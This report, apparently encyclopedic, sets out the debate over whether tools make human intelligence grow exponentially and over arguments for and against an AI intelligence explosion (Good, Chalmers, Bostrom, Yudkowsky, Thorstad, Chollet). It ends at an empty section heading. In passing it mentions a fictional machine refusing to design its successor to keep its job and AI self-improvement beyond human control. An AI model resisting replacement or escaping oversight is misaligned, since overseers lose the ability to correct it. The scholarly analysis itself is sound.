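# Can Tools Make Human Intelligence Grow Exponentially? The Question and the Intelligence-Explosion Argument

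## What is meant by tools, intelligence and exponential growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which each AI system designs a more capable successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and philosophers and AI researchers have argued over it ever since. One objection is that humans already improve themselves with tools, and this has brought growth without an explosion. For thousands of years, people have used tools to extend their senses, memory and powers of calculation, and have used each generation of tools to help build the next. Defenders reply that the human brain has stayed much the same throughout and has limited the process, and that machines able to design machines would remove that limit.

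Part of this disagreement is about words, because "tool", "intelligence" and "exponential" each have more than one sense and people on both sides shift between them.

### Tools

In this report, a tool is anything outside the body that extends perception, memory, calculation or coordination. The dictionary definition, a handheld device, is too narrow for this purpose. Heersmink (2021), in *Varieties of Artifacts*, prefers the term "artifact", meaning any material thing that people make to serve an aim, and includes satellite systems, songs and algorithms as well as hammers.

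A telescope extends perception by sending more light to the retina, so even a healthy eye can see things it could not see alone. Writing extends memory, and a calculator extends calculation. Printing and the internet extend coordination, because people who will never meet can work from the same knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places print in a series that runs from spoken language through pictures and writing to film and video, with more information reaching people across greater distances and longer periods of time. AI systems are also tools under this definition, at least as long as people are the ones using them.

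The boundaries between kinds of tools, and between tools and other things, are unclear. Writing serves coordination as much as memory, and Micronesian navigators use the night sky as a 32-point compass, though nobody made it. Hutchins, in *Cognitive Artifacts*, treats such cases as part of the same family and concedes that there is no agreement on where the family ends. The explosion argument needs a firm boundary only around the body, since the question is how far things outside it can keep improving while the brain inside it does not.

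### Two meanings of intelligence

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, blames much of the confusion about AI on unclear use of the word "intelligence", and distinguishes two meanings. The first is an individual's cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive abilities are part of this broader ability, but may be a small part. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, also takes rocket fuel, machine shops, textbooks and several thousand people.

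Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make nearly the same distinction. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and the Greek word "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. They also hold that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that machines would overtake human techne gradually. This inference is weaker than the distinction it rests on, because a wide range takes longer to cross than a narrow one only at a given speed, and the two sides dispute the speed.

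Unaided ability is what a person can do with the brain alone. Aided ability is what a person or a whole society can do with tools and stored knowledge. For individuals, the psychologist Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, called these "person-solo" and "person-plus". He noted that schools and psychology laboratories mostly test something close to the first, while nearly all serious work depends on the second. His example is an engineer who designs a bridge using tables of material strength, drawings, a computer-aided design system and the help of a team. Without these, the engineer would design a much worse bridge, or none.

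Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, goes further and calls the power of the unaided mind "highly overrated". But owning a tool does not automatically produce aided ability. Perkins cites research on students with word processors, who mostly corrected spelling and made small changes of style, and rarely used the functions for restructuring a text. Experienced writers did restructure their texts, as they had already done, painfully, by hand before they had word processors.

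The claim that human intelligence has grown enormously is true of aided ability but mostly false of unaided ability. The claim that AI will surpass human intelligence is ambiguous in the same way, because surpassing a civilisation with its libraries and supercomputers is much harder than surpassing one person without tools.

### A person with a calculator

John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, gives the example of multiplying 1,237 by 456. Doing this by hand means working out three partial products (7,422, 61,850 and 494,800) and adding them to get 564,072. Few people can hold all of that in their heads, but with a calculator it takes nine keystrokes.

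A person with a calculator is faster and makes fewer mistakes than the same person without one, but the person may not have improved at all. Hutchins argues that someone who writes a reminder and reads it later has not gained a better memory, but has done the memory task with different skills. Similarly, the calculator user presses keys and reads a display instead of carrying digits. Hutchins adds that the skills a tool replaces may weaken.

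Some tools do give users an ability they keep without the tool. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, pointed out in the magazine Nautilus that expert abacus users no longer need the physical abacus, because they have a working model of it in their heads. He calls such tools complementary. He calls the mechanical calculator competitive, because its workings are hidden and users lose the ability it gave them when they no longer have it.

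Using calculators apparently does not wither schoolchildren's skills much. Ellington (2000) pooled 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*. When pupils had calculators in the test, their computation and problem solving improved at every grade and ability level. When they were taught with calculators but tested without them, their problem solving still improved. Paper-and-pencil skills rose for low-ability pupils and for average pupils in high school, and stayed level for the rest. However, these pupils were also getting traditional mathematics lessons, and there were too few data to establish how well their skills lasted. The findings also do not cover adults who have not done long multiplication for twenty years.

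A calculator helps engineers a little in designing a better calculator, because they can do the arithmetic faster. Suppose arithmetic takes up a tenth of their hours. A calculator that makes it instantaneous saves a tenth of the design time, and one a thousand times better saves nothing more. Deciding what to build, laying out the circuit and getting a factory to make it still take as long as before. Each calculator therefore helps produce a better one, but most of this feedback loop depends on people and factories that the calculator does not speed up.

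### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the size of the quantity. In the table, all three start at 100 and reach 200 after two years.

| Year | Linear (adds 50 a year) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
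|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 3.5 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 3.75 | 288 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

For the first two years, an observer with rough measurements would struggle to tell the columns apart, but the last column grows without limit as year four approaches. Its doubling times (two years, one year, half a year and so on, adding up to four years) come from a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells. If computers did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of their speed would take half as long as the one before.

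Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The computer scientist Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, knew of no theoretical reason to expect it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinite value as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier point, perhaps after fitting well over a large range. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, as when a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. "Faster than exponential" and "hyperbolic" therefore have different meanings, although people often use them interchangeably.

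Exponential growth need not be fast. Felten's next post, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that earns 1% interest. The account grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double, and nobody calls it a wealth explosion. Computing power also grew exponentially, at about 60% a year, and improved roughly ten-billion-fold. A gain of that size takes about 49 years at that rate, and the savings account would grow by 63% in the same time. Felten remarks that even the ten-billion-fold gain did not fundamentally change the nature of human existence.

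An explosion need not be exponential either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress would then happen every year. If progress had been linear before, it would still be linear, only ten times steeper, but most people living through it would call it an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes a century of technological progress in a few years, which specifies a pace but not a growth law.

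Taken literally, the question of whether tools can make human intelligence grow exponentially is fairly easy. If people's ability with tools rises by a steady 2% a year, tools already do this. The hard questions are how fast the growth is, whether the rate is rising, and what keeps it from rising more.

### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

All of those questions assume that intelligence can be measured numerically. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, observes that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale" used. An exponential curve becomes a straight line when a measure is replaced by its logarithm, even though nothing in the world has changed.

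In chess, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on how skill is measured. An Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Felten's CITP post notes that computer ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. If designing machines is like playing chess, it argues, exponentially better designers will produce only linear progress, and there will be no explosion. But an engine that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that it is unclear which description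 is best. Felten's argument therefore also has to assume that skill at designing machines behaves like the rating rather than the odds, which chess results cannot establish.

The same thing has happened with measures of AI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares two popular graphs. One shows an index by the research group Epoch, which combines results on many tests into a single number and rises in a roughly straight line. The other shows the "time horizon" reported by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, timed on human professionals, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis considers the two graphs essentially the same, with the vertical axis transformed. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% or so in raw score corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon.

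If capability is proportional to time horizon, the exponential graph has an odd implication. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects a different explanation, which the numbers also fit. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, in which case a steady gain in a model's ability would show up as exponential growth in its time horizon.

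IQ scores don't measure amounts of intelligence. A test-maker ranks people, fits the ranks to a bell curve and sets the average at 100 by convention, so an IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than average, any more than 2°C is twice as hot as 1°C. Temperature eventually got a scale with a true zero, but intelligence has no such scale. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the hypothesis that machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human, but without a zero point it is hard to say what one order of magnitude would be. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions even the ranking, because there may be no single scale for AI systems and people if the systems are brilliant at some tasks and hopeless at others that people find obvious.

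Claims about growth depend less on the choice of scale in two cases. The first is hyperbolic growth, which is less arbitrary than exponential growth because a quantity that rises without limit by a certain date also does so on a logarithmic scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an exception: a machine's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when it stops making mistakes, but its reliability has only reached 100%. The second case is anything people can count in its own units, such as money or hours of work. Lewis judges economic measures the least bad, since they at least measure something people care about. However, they track aided ability and reveal little about people's own thinking.

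### Where the two claims part

The argument from tools is that people and their tools already form a self-improving system, and that its long record of growth without an explosion is the best guide to what AI will bring. The intelligence-explosion argument is that there has been no explosion because the system still depends on a nearly fixed human brain, and that progress will speed up drastically once machines can do the brain's part of the work.

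Someone can accept every historical fact in the first claim and still believe the second. They part on these questions:

- Is individual cognitive ability the main bottleneck in technological progress, or one among many, along with energy, factories, instruments and the time that experiments take?
- What fraction of the work of making better tools can only people do, with no help from the tools? This is the human share, and in the calculator example it was large.
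- Does each improvement give enough extra ability to find the next one, or do improvements get harder faster than ability grows?
- How short can one trip round the loop become, from one system to its successor?
- Could better tools for thought make the gains compound with people still doing the thinking?
- Is an AI system that designs AI systems a very good calculator, or does it replace the person who was holding the calculator?

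## The argument for an intelligence explosion

### Good's argument

In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early ideas. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, added a mechanism: once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already called the result an "explosion". Later writers mostly quote a paragraph from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which comes to this:

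1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. (This is the step that Good calls unquestionable.)
5. Therefore machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

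Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 is not. Suppose each machine takes ten years to design a successor that is 1% better. Steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but after a century the machines would be only about 10% better. An explosion requires improvements that are large, fast and sustained, and Good gave no argument that they would be.

Step 3 also has a smaller gap. Good compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of engineers design a modern computer, so a machine could be better than each of them and still worse than all of them working together. Good came closest to addressing this problem in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, one costing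 twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. This assumes that ability just above the human level is cheap to add, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether it is.

Good expected people and computers to do the best intellectual work in a close, "symbiotic" relationship until an ultraintelligent machine was built. The computer would do fast routine calculation, and the person would supply the imagination. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

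### Chalmers and the extendible method

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent has to pick a premise to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

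1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war could stop them, and so could a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

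Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has the same weakness, since making the simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. By contrast, the makers of a program that learns can improve its learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers expects at least one route to AI to be extendible in this way.

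Premise 3 restates Good's fourth step and gives a reason for it. People build a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If it is a correspondingly better designer, it can build a system more intelligent than any that people could have built, and that system can do the same in turn. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the total improvement approaches a limit of about 21%.

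Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer. Both points seem right, but Chalmers doesn't need the full thesis. It only has to hold for enough generations (forty-nine in the example), and intelligence could be replaced by any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, as long as other abilities that people care about rise with it.

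### Bostrom's ratio

Neither version gives a speed. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the effort's quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance still shows what the shape of the curve depends on. Suppose the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*.

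| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (1/*I*) | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | Proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion (*I*) | Constant | Linear |

In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system initially contributes as much effort as the outsiders do. With *I* = 1 at the start, the equation is d*I*/d*t* = *cI*(1 + *I*), where *c* is ln 2 divided by 18 months. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting value just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Benthall argues for the bottom row of the table, on the grounds that a system that picks the easiest improvements first will find the remaining ones harder, and growth will be linear, with no explosion.

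Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall because of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If roughly constant effort keeps doubling a quantity, each added unit must take less effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and only a huge increase in spending sustained the doublings. But at one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per added transistor still fell steeply. Thorstad's stronger objection is that computers' ability at actual tasks has not risen in step with their transistor counts.

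Some readers who took the possibility seriously also doubted that recalcitrance would be low. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on the book, one participant noted that spare hardware and unread text are one-off gains that developers have probably already used up. On this view, the case for a fast explosion has to rest on optimization power, the top of the ratio, growing enormously as more people, and then the system itself, join the work.

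### Yudkowsky's question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the step Good considered unquestionable as an open question. He asks how much further gain a mind gets when it uses its gains to improve itself. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which he offers as a simple example of the mathematics, not as evidence about minds.

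In the Chicago reactor in December 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, a number called *k*. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The reactor's output doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same *k* can therefore produce a manageable process or a disaster, depending on how long each generation takes.

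Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI, depending on *k*. If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", for instance because each further step in ability needs exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted economic doubling times of a month to a year. If *k* is well above 1 and delays are short, the result is an explosion.

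Yudkowsky expects the explosion, in large part because the delay between improvements could be short. A system that rewrites its own software, or rents more computers, doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies an investment about 6,300-fold in a year, which is far better than a single hundredfold return at the end of the year. But short delays only help if *k* is above 1. To argue that it is, Yudkowsky relies mainly on what machines can do that brains cannot, and on the fossil record.

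### Why a program differs from a person with tools

People have long used tools without setting off an intelligence explosion, and François Chollet and others take this as evidence against one. Yudkowsky replies that farming, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. People who hold this view think a computer program is free of this restriction in four ways.

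An artificial intelligence can be copied. Training an engineer takes about twenty years, and training the next one takes just as long. Once a program can do an engineer's work, a second copy costs only the computer that runs it, and it starts with everything the original had learned. Yudkowsky counts schooling and the slow process of explaining ideas in speech as mental work that people have to repeat.

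Faster hardware also makes a program run faster. A neuron can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a processor performs billions. Giving a person a faster computer reduces the time they spend waiting for it but doesn't speed up their thinking.

Enlarging works in much the same way. A program can run on three times the hardware, while no human researcher has three times the usual brain volume. Good had already used this point in answering a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor in order to keep its job. He pointed out that the machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

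Editing is the least certain of the four. Programmers can change an algorithm, test the change on a copy and discard it if it fails, which nobody can do with a brain. However, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be an artificial neural network that learns from reward much as a child does, and today's leading systems are networks of roughly that kind. Their abilities are spread over a vast number of connection strengths, not written in lines of code that an engineer could correct. Engineers improve these systems mostly by changing how they learn and training them again, which is slower than editing but much faster than raising a new generation of people.

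The four improvements are probably not equally valuable. Yudkowsky informally ranks better-designed minds as the most helpful, then larger or faster minds, then more minds, because no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work. If he is right, the world's growing number of researchers is a poor guide to what better machine researchers could do.

A person joined closely enough to machines might share some of these advantages. Chalmers counts a brain with implants, or one embedded in a sophisticated enough environment, as a possible AI+, but expects the biological core to limit its speed and perhaps its understanding. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that a technologically augmented brain could explode in intelligence, but says the explosion would be in the artificial part, which would increasingly dominate until the brain was superfluous.

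### The inference from hominid brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence that putting more resources into intelligence brings worthwhile gains comes from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets an early hominid's brain do the same work on less energy. If extra thinking brought little advantage, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain and put the saved energy into something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have increased the benefit of extra brain tissue relative to the energy it used, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

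Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in intelligence do not always need exponentially more hardware, since the whole path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took a roughly fourfold increase. He also concludes that returns did not collapse along the way. A mutation that gives an advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* probability of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000, the probability is about 2% and the spread takes about 1,800 generations. If each further improvement in the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, most such mutations would have vanished and the process would have stalled.

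Natural selection put fairly steady outside pressure on hominid brains, and they improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. He then "folds in" the curve by supposing that a mind improves itself and applies more pressure after each gain. In that case, the same curve of difficulty would produce rapid acceleration.

The first conclusion is fairly solid, but the folding-in step is much less certain. Evolution selects for reproductive success, and a small mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one, for instance if everyone wants to mate with the cleverest person available. Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from gaining the ability to pass on and accumulate knowledge, a step that a species can take only once. Yudkowsky considers several arguments for and against this possibility but doesn't settle it. He also admits that we can infer very little about the size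 of the returns from the fourfold figure, and that there has been no strong selection for larger brains lately, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. The difficulties in human engineering may also have little in common with those in evolution.

### Thorstad's objections, with replies

Thorstad disputes that growth will be sustained and accelerating, but he is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. Chalmers, Hutter and Yudkowsky all wrote before him, so in the arguments below they anticipate his objections but do not reply to him.

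He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that fast growth usually slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from that period predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The best reply is that large jumps in growth have happened before. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since industrialisation. Yudkowsky adds that the conclusion depends mostly on which precedent is chosen, since other people compare the hypothesis to Moore's law, or to prophecies of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. The historical jumps make another jump less extraordinary, but they do little to support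 the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He thinks machines would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems, not in who works on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts all of this and includes it in its model. But progress slows only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate, and effort can grow very fast if the researchers are programs. Moore's law held for decades while research productivity fell, because the industry kept adding people and money. Knowing whether machine effort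 would grow fast enough requires estimates of both its growth and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem for the explosion argument. As with the calculator, the part of the work that can't speed up limits the whole process. If that part is a tenth of the work, the process can get at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power plants could plausibly make up that tenth. Yudkowsky replies that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out of a reactor, but an intelligent system might do something equivalent to get around an obstacle. He is hoping that future systems will be clever enough, and some delays may be unavoidable. A better reply follows from Thorstad's own arithmetic, since research that goes ten times faster delivers a century of progress in a decade. The objection is strong against runaway growth but leaves room for a very large one-time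 acceleration.

Physical limits could also constrain growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and each new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics sets a ceiling, but think it very unlikely that human brains or present computers are near it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that training runs will reach power limits within a decade, after growing perhaps another 10,000-fold, and identifies software as the source of further gains. By one very rough measure, it estimates that large language models learn a hundred-thousandth as efficiently as a person, relative to the computation each uses. If that is anywhere near right, models could improve a lot on existing hardware.

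Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that underlie it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Part of this gap again comes from the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. The hominid record also weakens the objection, because a fourfold increase in brain size accompanied an enormous gain in ability. Thorstad is right, though, that nobody can extrapolate from transistor counts to intelligence. An explosion depends on how quickly machines get better at AI research, which chess ratings and weather forecasts measure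 poorly.

### Benthall's case for high recalcitrance

Benthall argues that recalcitrance is prohibitively high for one ability that a self-improving system can't do without, which is prediction. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs about how the world works and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation is better than an exact one.
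- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can get better data, which means going out and interacting with the world.

Only the data can grow without limit, and how fast they arrive depends partly on the outside world. A machine that only analyzes itself therefore soon runs out of improvements.

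But a ceiling matters only to a system that is close to it, and the estimate of learning efficiency above suggests that present systems are far away. A self-improving system can also buy hardware and run experiments. Many experiments in AI research run on computers, so the system can use computing time to generate much of the data itself. Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown and says that the argument isn't decisive. The argument does rule out an explosion in which a program cut off from the outside world reasons its way to superintelligence.

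### What defenders claim now

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, March 2025) distinguishes two claims that Good and many later writers treated as one.

The weaker claim is that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By their estimates, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these would let the number of AI researchers of a given quality grow about 25-fold a year. While AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth adds little to the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they expect within two decades and possibly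 much sooner, nearly all growth in research effort will come from AI.

They calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

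This leaves a wide margin in thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that physical obstacles raise the required effort by another factor of ten. But if an experiment takes a year and nothing can replace it, a million extra researchers will not shorten it. Their best answer is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics lag behind. Researchers with plenty of thinking capacity but little equipment would also plan each experiment far more carefully than anyone does today.

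The stronger claim is runaway growth through what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, which finds still better algorithms, without new hardware. This requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, and to keep doing so through many doublings. If the first generation of machine researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that one manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress comes in a short burst that starts slowing immediately. Estimates from several areas of software are mostly above this threshold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even, far less certain than Good's "unquestionably". They expect the loop to level off eventually, though perhaps only after algorithms have become many thousands of times more efficient.

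## The argument that people with tools already improve themselves without exploding

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, set out the argument from tools in 2017, in the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Chollet's argument has five steps:

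1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain achieves little without a suitable body, upbringing, environment and problem.
2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools and culture.
3. Civilisation is therefore already a self-improving system, because people use its tools and knowledge to make better ones.
4. Its progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks and counter-reactions grow along with it.
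5. Better brains, including artificial ones, will not change that.

Chollet takes civilisation as his example of a self-improving system and looks at what it has done, whereas Good had to imagine how such a system would behave. Chollet has also been more modest about his conclusion than his title suggests. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an excerpt from a later interview, he calls it an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

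### What a brain can do alone

In the full Lex Fridman Podcast interview, François Chollet complains that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as something they can consider in isolation, like the height of a building. He thinks it comes from a brain, a body and an environment together. In his essay, he doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language when they return to human culture.

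Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concludes that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answers that nearly all of those problems have no pattern, and that the real world is full of patterns. His example is a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.

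A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is slightly better than Laplace's rule for a coin that really has that bias, but useless for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule learns either bias within a couple of hundred flips. A person is more general still, and would soon notice that a coin was repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would go on giving heads a chance of about one in three. So "more general" has a clear meaning in a world with patterns, and the theorem doesn't contradict this.

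Chollet's simpler point, that abilities take experience to develop, still holds. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience but not that it needs a lot. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and far surpassed human players, who had centuries of recorded games to learn from. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass the human grasp of scientific method in the same way. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play it millions of times, and know who won each time. Only some research is like this, so AlphaGo Zero's three days are weak evidence of how long a machine would need to learn, say, what makes a chip factory work.

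### What exceptional people show

Chollet argues that if intelligence were what limited people's achievements, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and have extraordinary power over their lives, but most don't. He says that Einstein succeeded because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally gifted people today remain in ordinary jobs like the one Einstein had at the patent office.

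Yudkowsky replies that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He also argues that it can't have contained much new machinery, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If a mental ability needed ten parts and half the population carried the gene for each, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and people differ only in details. On this view, the difference between an average person and Einstein is a very small part of how much minds can differ.

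He suggests testing any argument against superhuman intelligence by asking whether it would also rule out humans surpassing chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude, quite wrongly, that a better brain makes little difference.

The test counts against the inference from exceptional people, but it does not show that the next improvement in brains would bring as large a gain as the last one. Chollet is also probably right that many gifted people never meet a problem worthy of them, but this limits software less. If a program has Einstein's ability, its owners can assign a copy of it to every open problem.

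### Intelligence outside the brain

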